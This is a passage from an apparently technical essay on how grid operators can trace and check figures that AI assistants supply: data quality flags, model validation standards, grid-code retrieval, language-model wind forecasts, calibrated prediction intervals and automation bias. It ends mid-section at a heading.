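Consecutive bus numbers make such mistakes hard to notice, because a label that is off by one nearly always belongs to another real bus. LTB's *MATPOWER*, a reference page for users of a simulation toolkit, describes bus numbers only as positive integers, so a company can leave gaps. On a network numbered from 101 to 509, an answer about "bus 5" would be obviously wrong.

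Looking equipment up by name is a better remedy. The code in powfacpy's *Network Matrices and Pandapower Interface* finds the bus named "Bus 05" and then takes its index. The document describes a tool that transfers networks from a commercial simulator to pandapower. Before the transfer, the code makes all names unique, since searching for a duplicated name could return the wrong bus. A grid company would use its own asset numbers and have the gate check each figure together with its asset number. The index would stay in the execution record because an engineer might need it to rerun the case.

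### Quality flags on live data

Control rooms already keep a small amount of provenance for each measurement. Substation equipment can send quality flags with a reading to warn of problems with it. IEC 60870-5-104, a protocol many grid companies use, has flags for a reading that is invalid, out of date, outside the measurable range, blocked from updating, or substituted by a person or a program. Operators may therefore need to treat two readings of 1.062 p.u. very differently if one arrived two seconds ago and somebody entered the other by hand yesterday.

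A reading can easily lose its flags when it reaches the operator through a language model. If the tool that reads live data returns only "1.062", nothing in the model's input shows that the reading is a day old, and the operator who sees the answer can't tell either. The tool should return the value together with its timestamp and flags, and the software should display a warning next to any flagged figure.

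Calculated figures are harder, because a state estimate combines thousands of readings. A few of these are flagged at almost any time, so a system that marked every result with a flagged input as suspect would mark nearly everything. A more useful test is to repeat the calculation without the doubtful readings. The operator could ignore the flags if the loading in the illustrative record moved from 92.4% to 92.6%, but would need to know before doing anything else if it moved to 101%.

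The North American standard closest to this problem is NERC's TOP-010-1(i), which took effect in the United States in 2018. It requires transmission operators to have criteria for judging the quality of real-time data, a way to show that quality to control room operators, and a procedure for resolving problems with whoever supplies the data. It sets similar requirements for the quality of the analysis behind real-time assessments. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) retires six other standards and leaves this one in place. NERC revises its standards often, so a company should confirm which version is in force.

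TOP-010-1(i) predates language models, but a company defeats part of the standard's purpose if it shows operators a warning on the original display and then lets an assistant repeat the same figure without the warning.

### Models that have to match the grid

Good readings don't help much if the solver's model of the network is wrong. The order FERC published in February 2026 approves five standards on model data. They respond to problems with solar plants, wind farms and batteries, most of which connect to the grid through inverters. NERC had described in a dozen reports how some of these cut their output or disconnected when voltage or frequency changed. In 2023 FERC directed NERC to write standards that would give planners and operators better data and models.

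| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| MOD-032-2 | Data that companies must supply for planning models |
| IRO-010-6 | Data for reliability coordinators, now including inverter-based plants |
| TOP-003-8 | The same for transmission operators and balancing authorities |
| MOD-033-3 | Comparison of planning models with the behaviour of the real grid |
| MOD-026-2 | Checks on the dynamic models of generators and other equipment |

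The order also approves two definitions that are easy to confuse. Model verification means confirming, from design documents and settings, that a model's structure and values represent the equipment. Model validation means comparing simulation results with measurements. If a technician changes a wind farm's voltage controls on site, the farm's model might still match every design document and pass verification. Only a comparison with the farm's measured behaviour would reveal the change.

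Under MOD-033-3, planning coordinators must compare power-flow results with actual system behaviour at least once every 24 months, and do the same for a dynamic simulation of a local event. A grid that is gaining new solar plants can change a lot in two years, so a figure's record should include the date of the model's last comparison and the size of the difference. A power-flow solution can have a power-balance residual of only 0.0004 MW even if the model's flows differed from measured flows by 30 MW at the last comparison.

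The new versions of IRO-010 and TOP-003 require the models that companies submit for operations to be consistent with those they submit for planning, but allow modifications for operating purposes. An assistant with access to both kinds of model may therefore give two different loadings for the same line, each correct for its own model. Recording the model version with each figure lets readers see why the two differ.

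As FERC describes them, the five standards govern the data and the models. They don't require a company to attach the model's history to each figure it calculates, so a company that wants this has to set it up itself.

### Limits taken from documents

Some figures come from documents rather than a solver. A voltage limit usually comes from a grid code, a line rating from an engineering document, and a time limit from an operating procedure. The record for each of these figures must show both its source and where it applies.

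The first details to record are the jurisdiction and voltage level. An upper limit of 420 kV was correct for Portugal's 400 kV network before the 2025 blackout but not for Spain's, and it does not apply to a 220 kV line. The record also needs the unit and the base, since 1.05 p.u. is a higher voltage on a nominal 400 kV base than on a nominal 380 kV base.

The edition and the effective date are separate entries because the newest edition isn't always the one in force. FERC approved MOD-033-3 in February 2026, with an implementation plan that sets when it replaces MOD-033-2. A search tool that always returned the latest version could lead someone to apply a requirement too early. Both entries also matter for past events, since someone investigating an incident from last year needs the limit that applied then, even if it has since changed.

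Rojas and colleagues recommend splitting documents into short extracts and filtering the search by labels such as jurisdiction, voltage level and effective date to find the right passage. If the extracts don't support an answer, the model should reply that there is insufficient evidence. However, their worked example cites its source only as "Distribution Grid Code, Sec. 7.3.1, chunk #12", which identifies the clause but not the edition, country or date. The example is meant for teaching, but a utility that copied its format would have trouble telling a current limit from a superseded one.

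The labels must also be correct. A table of limits may state the voltage level only in its heading, and splitting the document can separate the heading from the numbers. Each extract must therefore keep the labels of the document and section it came from, and someone must check those labels when a new edition arrives.

Documents differ in authority as well as in scope. Meng and colleagues point out that a grid code can set a mandatory limit, whereas a simulation result in a journal holds only under that study's assumptions, and an informal design note may be only an idea to test. A language model that receives all of them as similar pieces of text can easily present a research assumption as a rule. When two sources conflict because they cover different equipment or periods, Meng and colleagues would keep both, with their conditions, instead of making the system choose one.

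A program can cite the right clause and still pass the wrong limit to the solver. In Rojas and colleagues' sample grid code, generation must be curtailed only once an overvoltage has lasted more than 60 seconds. If a program drops that condition, it will recommend cutting generation after every brief overvoltage, and each recommendation will cite the correct clause. To find such an error, an engineer has to compare the original text, the extracted rule and the case that the solver ran. Meng and colleagues suggest testing a system by planting an outdated clause among its documents, then tracing whether the system detects the clause or lets it change the constraints and the final conclusion.

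## Forecasts and estimates that no solver can confirm

With a complete record, an engineer can rerun yesterday's power flow and check the figure against the circuit equations. Rerunning a forecast of tomorrow's wind output, tomorrow's demand or the length of a repair only produces the same forecast, and the engineer can't tell whether it was right until the outcome is known.

Grid companies need such figures. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of Texan demand, lists forecasting demand and supply among its core responsibilities in its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Mistakes can be expensive. On 8 January 2025, less wind than forecast helped push the British balancing price to £2,900 per MWh, according to Somers's *The Cost of Coverage* (2026).

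Rojas and colleagues accept that their rule only partly applies where no trusted solver exists. The remaining checks cover whether the output has the right format, lies in a possible range, fits the historical data and, later, proves accurate. They want the system to report a prediction with this evidence and its uncertainty, and not to present it as solver-verified. Their wind study shows that the format and range checks can establish little.

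### Nine language-model forecasts and a small neural network

The data came from a wind farm with 134 turbines, which recorded wind speed, wind direction, temperature and power every ten minutes for 245 days in 2020. Rojas and colleagues gave each language model 14 days of a turbine's history and asked for its output over the next 48 hours, as 288 numbers. They tried three prompts:

- The plain prompt contained the raw history and a one-line request.
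- The detailed prompt added a strict output format and some physics. Power is near zero below 3 m/s, then rises with the cube of the wind speed, and levels off near 1,500 kW.
- The weather prompt also gave wind speeds for the 48 hours ahead, and compressed the history into 16 levels to save space.

The comparison model was a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a small neural network that reads a series step by step. It was the baseline in a 2022 forecasting contest on the same data. The table gives the contest's score in kW, and lower is better. *BUAA_BIGSCity* (Jiang, Han and Wang, 2023) defines this score as the average of the mean absolute error and the root-mean-square error.

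| Forecaster | 3 hours | 6 hours | 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, plain | 147 | 407 | 1,072 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, detailed | 525 | 382 | 403 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, weather | 439 | 435 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4, plain | 231 | 740 | 726 |
| GPT-5.4, detailed | 194 | 551 | 696 |
| GPT-5.4, weather | 168 | 637 | 522 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain | 366 | 308 | 531 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, detailed | 167 | 244 | 661 |
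| Claude Sonnet 4.6, weather | 1,105 | 558 | 354 |
| GRU | 154 | 204 | 316 |

Gemini with the plain prompt had the best score at three hours and the worst at 48 hours. Claude with the weather prompt had the worst score at three hours but the second-best among the language-model forecasts at 48. The GRU was close to the best at three hours and clearly the best at six. The three-hour scores were therefore a poor basis for choosing a forecaster for day-ahead planning.

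Some change in ranking between forecast horizons is normal. A turbine's present output is a good guide to the next hour or two, while output two days ahead depends on how the weather changes. The ranking of conventional methods changes too. *KDD CUP 2022 Wind Power Forecasting Team 88VIP Solution* (2022), a contest entry on the same wind farm, reports that boosted decision trees did better over the first six hours and a GRU did better over the first day.

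But that can't fully explain the large swings in the table. Errors usually grow with the horizon, yet Gemini's error with the weather prompt nearly halved between 3 and 48 hours. A worked example in the tutorial, covering one turbine over one two-day period, may explain why. Its errors of 189.8 and 292.3 kW match the table's 48-hour entry for Gemini with the weather prompt (189.79 and 292.34 kW), so the best long-range result may describe a single forecast. If the other entries are also based on so little data, testing on a different day could change their ranking.

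The weather prompt also had an advantage that no real forecaster gets, because its "forecast" came from ERA5, a reanalysis, meaning a reconstruction of past weather made after the event from observations. The prompt therefore contained information about the wind on the days the model had to predict. Somers uses ERA5 as the record of actual wind, and gives forecasters only weather forecasts that would already have been published, allowing six hours for delivery. With real forecasts, the weather prompt would probably lose some of its lead at 48 hours.

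### A forecast that passed every check

Claude's three-hour forecasts with the weather prompt were off by an average of 1,102 kW, for a turbine that produces about 1,500 kW at most. The study's checks would not have rejected them. The checks covered only the format, including the number of values, and whether each value lay between 0 and 1,500 kW, so a correctly formatted forecast of 1,400 kW for a windless morning would pass.

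A constant forecast of 750 kW would have been more accurate. The output stays roughly between 0 and 1,500 kW, so that forecast can't miss by much more than 750 kW. Gemini's 48-hour forecast with the plain prompt missed by 1,031 kW on average, so it was also less accurate than the constant forecast.

The range check is even weaker if software clips the values, as Rojas and colleagues describe. Clipping turns an absurd forecast of 5,000 kW into 1,500 kW, which then passes the check. Rejecting the answer would at least show the user that something had gone wrong.

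A more demanding check compares the start of the forecast with the latest measurement. If a turbine is producing 1,400 kW now and the forecast for ten minutes' time is 200 kW, someone should ask why. Forecasters extend this idea into a baseline called persistence, which assumes that output will stay the same. Persistence takes no effort to produce, so a language model that can't beat it on past days shouldn't supply the figure. The wind study didn't include persistence, so we can't tell whether even its good three-hour scores were better than this baseline.

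### An error measure that cannot be right

The table's 48-hour score for the GRU averages two figures, a mean absolute error (MAE) of 351.34 kW and a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 280.28 kW. No set of forecasts can produce that pair. If $e_i$ is the error of forecast $i$ out of $n$, then

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|e_i|, \qquad \mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i^2}$$

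Squaring gives large errors more weight. Two errors of 100 and 300 kW have an MAE of 200 kW and an RMSE of 224 kW. In general,

$$\mathrm{RMSE}^2 - \mathrm{MAE}^2 = \mathrm{Var}(|e_i|) \ge 0$$

because the difference is the variance of the error sizes, and a variance can't be negative. The GRU's figures give −44,883. Averaging over several turbines doesn't excuse this, since the rule holds for each turbine and therefore for the average.

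Somebody probably swapped the two numbers. The score is their average, so swapping them doesn't change it. *Long-term Wind Power Forecasting with Hierarchical Spatial-Temporal Transformer* (2023) reports errors of 40.92 and 46.40 MW for a GRU on the whole of the same wind farm, with the smaller number first, as the arithmetic requires.

The slip affects the 48-hour comparison between the GRU and Gemini with the weather prompt. As printed, the GRU has the lower RMSE, at 280 kW against 292 kW. Swapping the numbers back would make Gemini better on both measures.

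Anyone can run this test on a supplier's figures without seeing the data. The other 29 pairs in the study pass it. The gap between the two measures also shows how much the errors vary in size. Claude's RMSE at three hours was only 6 kW above its MAE of 1,102 kW, so its errors were all of similar size and the forecast was badly wrong throughout.

### What a 90% interval promises

An operator can't judge from a single forecast figure, such as 600 kW, whether to prepare for 550 kW or 100 kW. A prediction interval makes this possible by giving a range and the probability that the outcome will fall inside it. Such intervals are calibrated if outcomes fall inside them as often as the stated probability implies. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a model can forecast accurately and still give misleading intervals.

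Suppose a control room receives a forecast of noon wind output every day for 100 days, each with a 90% interval. About 90 of the outcomes should fall inside their intervals. Chance typically moves that count by about three in either direction, so 86 would be no cause for concern. A count of 75 would be strong evidence that the intervals are too narrow and that anyone who used them to size reserves held too little. This test assumes that the days are reasonably independent. A hundred consecutive half-hourly forecasts would cover only about two days, and one storm could push most of the outcomes outside their intervals.

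Counting hits isn't enough, because an interval of 0 to 1,500 kW would always contain the outcome and be of no use. The Winkler score penalises both width and misses. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ and an outcome $y$ it is

$$W = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,\max(l - y,\; y - u,\; 0)$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted share of misses, here 0.1. Each kilowatt of miss therefore costs as much as 20 kW of width. If the interval is 400 to 900 kW and the turbine produces 950, the score is 500 + 20 × 50 = 1,500, exactly what the useless interval gets. Had the turbine produced 850 kW, the score would have been 500.

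### Building the interval from past errors

Conformal prediction is a way to correct intervals by using a forecaster's own record, without assuming anything about how the forecaster works. In the version that Somers applies to wind, each past forecast gets a score

$$s = \max(l - y,\; y - u)$$

An outcome 30 kW above the interval scores 30. An outcome inside it, 50 kW from the nearer end, scores −50.

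With 99 past forecasts and a 90% target, the method sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. If that score is 60 kW, the method widens the next interval by 60 kW at each end, from 400–900 kW to 340–960 kW. If the score is negative, the interval shrinks.

If the new forecast is no different in kind from the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90. The guarantee therefore holds even for a poor forecaster, but the intervals will be wide.

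Somers tested six forecasting methods, none of them a general-purpose language model, on two British wind farms. At one farm, the 90% intervals from a boosted-tree model's day-ahead forecasts contained only 83% of outcomes. Correcting the intervals raised this to 90% and increased their average width from 38% to 41% of the farm's capacity.

The corrected intervals also allow a fair comparison between the tree model and persistence, because both methods' intervals now contain about 90% of outcomes. Half an hour ahead, the persistence interval was 25% of capacity wide and the tree model's was 21%. A day ahead, the widths were 111% and 41%. An interval wider than the farm's capacity is uninformative, so the model is useful for day-ahead planning but adds little just before delivery.

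### When the weather is unlike the record

The guarantee holds only if the forecasts are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference. Wind forecasts don't meet this condition, because windy hours tend to follow windy hours and winter differs from summer. Somers uses at most the latest 1,000 errors, or about three weeks of half-hours, so the interval for a gale after three calm weeks would be based mostly on calm weather.

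In his results, day-ahead intervals covered close to 90% of outcomes on average, but for several methods they were too wide in light winds and too narrow in strong ones. Sorting past errors by forecast wind speed and correcting each group separately fixed most of this. Every method then covered 87 to 92% of outcomes when the forecast was for wind above 11 m/s, and the intervals were slightly narrower overall.

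The grouping depends on the weather forecast, however, and in 16% of strong-wind periods the forecast was for average wind. Coverage in those periods fell to about 55%, with or without correction, yet the interval would have looked normal to the operator. Across all strong-wind periods, nearly all the energy outside the intervals came from output above the upper limit. Excess output is less alarming than a shortfall, but it can overload a line.

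Several remedies exist, and each has a limit. One is to give more weight to past errors made in similar conditions. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives the weight for a case with conditions $x$ as

$$w(x) = \frac{dP_{\text{test}}(x)}{dP(x)}$$

which is how common such conditions are now, divided by how common they were in the record. For conditions that never occurred in the record the denominator is zero, and there is no error to reweight. A record of ordinary winters would have been little help in the Texan cold spell of February 2021.

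Another remedy is to widen the intervals after each miss and narrow them after each hit. In Somers's tests, the best such rule, chosen with hindsight, improved the Winkler score by 3.5% for forecasts half an hour ahead but made it 1% worse for forecasts a day ahead. The day-ahead result is unsurprising, because a miss becomes known only a day later, when a storm that caused it may have passed.

A company can at least check whether coverage falls in stormy weather. An average of 90% can combine 98% in calm months with 82% in stormy ones. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) recommends also calculating coverage over a moving window of 100 forecasts. Separate figures for storms, heatwaves and cold spells would be even more useful, though they will be rough because such events are few.

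Even good forecast intervals for each hour don't show how errors combine over a day. If errors in different hours were independent, the chance that all 24 hourly outcomes would fall inside their 90% intervals would be only 8%. Real errors tend to persist from one hour to the next, which changes both that chance and the size of the swings between hours. In *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a computing cluster with 448 processors and found that treating the hours as independent led to unrealistic swings and excessive reserves. Estimating this persistence from past errors cut the cost of reserves by 7 to 11%.

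### Whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy

A language model will supply an interval or a percentage if asked, but only comparing such figures with outcomes can show whether they are informative.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) made that comparison with 1,000 questions about numbers that appeared in the news after the models' training ended. Eleven models could search older articles and gave 90% intervals for their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1% of the true values inside its intervals, followed by GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 did worst, with 61.5%. At these rates, an operator who relied on Gemini's intervals would find the true value outside them about twice as often as expected, and with DeepSeek's almost four times as often.

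Intervals tended to be wider where the models' estimates were worse, so their width gave some indication of accuracy. Asking for a specific level of confidence also helped. GPT-5.4's coverage was 68% when the prompt left the level open and seven points higher when it asked for 90%. Coverage fell as the quantities grew, and most models were below 65% for answers above 100,000.

Asking a model for a higher confidence level may not make its intervals more reliable. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested models on estimation puzzles where the answer is a power of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% confidence and 64% of the time when it was asked for 99%. The models tested were small and are now old, but the result gives reason not to assume that a model's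 99% interval is more reliable than its 90% interval.

Models are also overconfident in the answers they choose. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports tests in which models rated their confidence in each of four mutually exclusive options. The four ratings should add up to 100%, but the totals averaged between 198 and 315%, depending on the method, when each option appeared as the model's own answer, and between 135 and 243% when it appeared as the user's. So a model's confidence in a forecast it has just given is unreliable, and presenting the forecast as someone else's work reduces the bias without removing it.

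None of these tests used wind output or grid demand, and a model might do better on quantities with a daily pattern and a known maximum. Newer models may also improve, since coverage generally rose from one generation to the next in Qin and Andriushchenko's results. Until someone has tested models on grid data, a utility has no reason to assume that a model's 90% ranges will contain the true value about 90% of the time.

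The stated interval can still be a starting point. Epstein and colleagues applied conformal correction to the models' intervals, using separate questions with known answers, and brought coverage close to the stated levels. A utility could do the same with its past forecasts, but they must come from the same model and prompt. If the supplier replaces the model, the old errors no longer apply and the utility has to collect new ones.

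### Leaving the forecast to a forecasting model

Rojas and colleagues treat wind forecasting as a task without a trusted tool, yet their formal definition includes forecasting models among the trusted tools. Treating these models as trusted tools is more useful. Nobody can confirm a forecast in advance, but a forecasting model can have explicit assumptions, a fixed version and a record of past errors. The language model can then retrieve and explain the forecast, as it would a solver's result.

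The argument for letting the language model forecast is convenience. It can take in turbine data, weather and written advice together, and Rojas and colleagues note that moving to a new wind farm means editing a prompt instead of retraining. Purpose-built forecasting models now offer much of this. In *FETS Benchmark*, Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026) tested models pretrained on large collections of time series, several of which also accept weather data. On 54 energy datasets, the best model, Chronos-2, had a median normalised error of 0.472 without any training on the site, compared with 0.611 for XGBoost, a standard boosted-tree method trained on each site's full history. The benchmark did not include chat models, so it doesn't show whether they would forecast more accurately, but it removes the main reason for using one.

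Some figures that a solver computes also depend on forecasts. A study of tomorrow's line loadings is only as accurate as the wind forecast it uses. The software should therefore run the solver again with the upper end of the wind forecast interval and show the operator both loadings.

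## How an operator should judge a figure supplied by AI

One sentence from an AI assistant can combine a measured current, a forecast of tomorrow's demand and a rating from a manual. Each can be wrong in a different way, and the operator reading the sentence may have only minutes to decide whether to act on it. The five questions below start with the quickest checks:

1. What kind of figure is it?
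2. Which tool produced it, and from data of what time?
3. Does it fit the displays, the limits and simple arithmetic?
4. Can a second source confirm it?
5. What happens if it is wrong?

The last question decides how much work the other four deserve, so it helps to have a rough answer to it before starting.

### Kind, tool and time

| Kind | Example | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Circuit 2 is carrying 800 A | Time of the reading and any quality flag |
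| Computed | Circuit 2 would carry 1,400 A if circuit 1 tripped | Tool, case and time of the data |
| Forecast | Demand will peak at 18:00 | Interval and recent errors |
| Quoted | The line's rating is 1,250 A | Document, edition and scope |
| Generated | "Probably around 110%", with no tool or document behind it | Nothing to check, so ask a tool |

Some figures combine a computed value with a quoted one. A loading of 112%, for example, is a computed current divided by a quoted rating, and it is wrong if either is wrong.

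Operators should treat a figure as generated if it doesn't link to a tool's output or a document, however reasonable it looks. Unaided models correctly answered an average of 39% of Chowdhury and colleagues' hard questions, and only 22% of those on operating limits. Newer models did better, but operators should still use a generated figure only as a reason to run a proper calculation.

For a computed figure, the operator should be able to answer the second question from the attached record. The operator also needs to know whether the solver issued any warnings, which Meng and colleagues want a person to review. The age of the data matters most just after switching.

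### Checking a warning with simple arithmetic

The fictional Ashby–Norton line from the earlier example has two 220 kV circuits, each rated at 1,250 A. An assistant warns that circuit 2 would reach 1,400 A, or 112% of its rating, if circuit 1 tripped. The display shows 800 A and about 300 MW on each circuit.

First, the two readings should agree with each other. For a three-phase line, the apparent power is

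$$S = \sqrt{3}\,V I = 1.732 \times 220 \times 0.8 \approx 305\ \text{MVA}$$

with voltage in kilovolts and current in kiloamperes. Active power of 300 MW fits. If the display showed 150 MW, either one reading would be wrong or the line would be carrying an unusual amount of reactive power.

Next, the operator can work out which answers are possible. When circuit 1 trips, some of its current moves to circuit 2 and the rest takes other routes. The current on circuit 2 becomes roughly

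$$I_2' = I_2 + k\,I_1$$

where $k$ is the share that moves across. If nothing moved, circuit 2 would stay at 800 A, or 64%. If everything moved, it would carry 1,600 A, or 128%. A warning of 112% lies inside this range, but the operator could question a warning of 150% straight away.

An earlier study can narrow the range. Suppose a study that afternoon put circuit 2 at 1,155 A after the same outage, with each circuit carrying 660 A beforehand. Circuit 2 then picked up (1,155 − 660) / 660, or 75%, of the lost circuit's current. If the same equipment is in service now, the share should be about the same, and a one-line hand calculation gives 800 + 0.75 × 800 = 1,400 A, which agrees with the warning.

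The agreement doesn't confirm the readings of 800 A. To check them, the operator can compare readings from the two ends of the line, or add up the flows into and out of a substation. Choi and colleagues propose automating such comparisons, both within a substation and between neighbouring substations.

### A second source, and the cost of being wrong

A second source is useful only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. Two displays that take their values from the same state estimator count as one source, and so do two assistants that read the same network file. Better choices are a meter at the far end of the line, a different solver with separately loaded data, the neighbouring company's control room, or a call to someone at the substation.

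The fifth question has two parts, because acting on a false warning and ignoring a true one have different consequences. If the overload warning is false, the operator may pay some generators to change their output unnecessarily. If it is true and nobody acts, the conductor overheats and sags, and may touch a tree.

### The same warning with minutes and with hours

Suppose first that circuit 1 tripped at 15:10, moments ago, and the assistant reports circuit 2 at 112%. The company's emergency rating allows up to 1,500 A for 15 minutes. Because the outage has actually happened, the operator can look for a measurement instead of judging a calculation. If the meters at Ashby and Norton both read about 1,390 A, the operator has answered the first four questions in less than a minute.

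The current at Ashby should have risen when circuit 1 tripped, so if the meter there still reads 800 A, the reading is suspect and does not justify dismissing the warning. The meter may have frozen. The time of the reading and the meter at Norton should show whether it has.

The operator also has to judge the advice that comes with the warning. Circuit 2 is 150 A, or about 57 MVA, over its normal rating. If the assistant recommends moving 20 MW of generation from one end of the region to the other, that won't be enough, because it takes at most about 20 MW off the line. A larger shift is easy to undo, so the operator can start it while confirming the details, but disconnecting customers needs firmer evidence.

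Now suppose it is 22:00, and a crew plans to take circuit 1 out for repair at 06:00. The assistant warns that circuit 2 will reach 112% at 08:00. The number is the same as before, but it now depends on a forecast, so the operator can't confirm it with a meter. However, the outage is eight hours away, so the operator can spend an hour checking the number with little downside.

The operator can ask for the loading at both ends of the demand forecast's interval, which might be 99% and 121%. A planner can check whether a transformer now under repair will be back by morning, and whether the rating comes from the current schedule. A second engineer can run the study in another program. If the overload is real, the company can move the repair to a quieter hour. If the warning is false, the worst result is a late repair. At 08:00 somebody should compare the measured current with the prediction to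 help judge how far to trust the next prediction.

### How often a warning is true

Even an accurate system can produce mostly false warnings if the thing it looks for is rare. In the following illustration, with invented numbers, a system examines 10,000 cases a day, each of them one line under one simulated outage. Ten are real overloads. The system detects 99% of real overloads and wrongly warns in 1% of the other cases. The chance that a given warning is real is

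$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 9\%$$

where $b$ is the share of cases that are real overloads (the base rate), $s$ is the share of these that the system detects, and $f$ is the false-warning rate. Operators would see about 110 warnings a day, of which ten were real.

The share of cases that are real overloads changes with conditions. On a very hot afternoon with several lines out, it is perhaps 5%, and the same warning is then right 84% of the time. An operator who has learned on quiet days to ignore these warnings would be wrong to ignore them that afternoon.

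An independent second check helps a great deal. If it confirms 95% of real overloads and wrongly confirms 2% of false warnings, a warning that passes both checks is real about 82% of the time. But the second check would also reject one real overload every two days, so an operator should lower the priority of a warning that fails it rather than delete the warning.

A system whose figures come from a solver should do much better than 1%, since most of its false warnings would come from bad inputs. Each company has to measure its own rate by logging how many warnings proved real, counting normal and stressed days separately.

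By the same numbers, when this system gives no warning, the chance of a hidden overload is about one in 100,000. If the system has stopped working, the lack of a warning is not evidence either way and the chance goes back to one in 1,000, though the screen may look the same.

### Alarms that stopped without notice

Operators in Ohio faced this situation on 14 August 2003, the day of a blackout that cut off power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The official account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). According to BTW Media's summary of the report's chronology, the alarm and logging function at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed at about 14:14. The grid was still within its limits shortly before 15:05, so the lack of alarms probably looked normal for a while.

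At 15:05:41 the first 345 kV line went out of service after touching a tree. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* describes how the failed alarm left operators unaware that three high-voltage lines had gone out this way, so they took no action that might have contained the problem. After about an hour of further line losses and falling voltage, the failure spread across the region.

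The task force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* identifies two gaps at FirstEnergy that match questions in the procedure above. The company had no procedures to keep its operators continually aware of whether their critical monitoring tools were working. It also didn't routinely use effective contingency analysis, which could have served as a second source when the alarms were silent.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". Tools will fail again, so someone must be responsible for noticing when they do.

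No language model was involved, but one could easily cause the same problem. An assistant connected to a failed alarm server would report no new alarms, and its summary would match its input. An operator should therefore treat "no violations" as a claim that needs a source and a time. The software can help by showing the time of the last incoming message beside every all-clear and by regularly sending a test alarm through the whole chain.

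### Fluency, detail, citations and explanations

A good test of any evidence is whether it would look different if the figure were wrong. In terms of odds,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{figure right})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{figure wrong})}$$

A reading from a meter at the far end of the line gives a large likelihood ratio, because it would probably differ from a false figure. Fluent writing gives a ratio close to 1, because a language model writes equally good sentences about a loading of 92% or 112%. Extra decimal places make a figure look calculated but are no better as evidence, because a model can generate 112.37% as easily as 112%.

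A citation makes a figure more credible only after someone has opened the source and confirmed that it contains the figure, is the right edition and covers the right equipment. Nobody seems to have tested whether citations lead grid operators to check figures more or merely reassure them.

A model's explanation is weak evidence that its figure is right, because the model can write one for any figure. It can explain 112% by pointing to high demand and the loss of the parallel circuit, or 92% by pointing to the other routes that share the flow. An explanation is still useful if it contains claims the operator can check, such as "transformer T3 is out of service".

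Readers are also poor at noticing what an explanation leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online participants one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and asked whether it contained an error. Some explanations were sound, and the others had one planted flaw.

| Explanation | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
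| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing a necessary step | 39.4% |
| Contradicting itself | 69.0% |
| Containing an invented detail | 66.3% |

Participants who missed a flaw in an explanation trusted the model almost as much as those who had read a sound one. The study used moral judgements, which can't be checked against a measurement as a line loading can, and some participants may have thought a missing step too obvious to need stating. Still, grid advice carries a similar danger, because an explanation of a line loading can be correct in every sentence and yet omit a transformer that is out for repair. The list of outages in the figure's record makes such an omission easier to notice.

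### Experiments on relying too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount contrary information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms known from fields such as aviation: people overlook problems that the system doesn't flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. The first resembles what happened at FirstEnergy.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each rated their concern about ten remotely monitored patients on a scale from 0 to 10. In some cases they also saw an AI prediction of an emergency, AI notes on the relevant data, or both. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, their performance fell by more than 100%, which presumably means they worried more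 about stable patients than about those in danger.

Participants followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, and the notes had very little influence even when they didn't support it. A control room display that shows a loading figure from an AI in large red digits, with the evidence in small type below, might well have the same effect.

In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct an AI's data-labelling mistakes when doing so took extra work. People who thought well of AI also corrected fewer mistakes. A utility should therefore make rejecting a figure as quick as accepting it. If it requires a written reason for rejecting a figure, it should also require one for accepting it.

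Operators may also judge the assistant's figure better if they make the notepad estimate before reading it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw a model's two most likely answers to a question. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, seeing these answers clearly raised people's accuracy when the model was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

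These results may overstate the problem for experts. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks suited to their work, while many of the nine relied on paid online workers with no stake in the outcome. The bias was much weaker in the studies that found it among experts doing realistic tasks. Most of the Ohio State participants were undergraduates, so working nurses might have been less swayed by the red bar.

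### What grid operators did with AI advice

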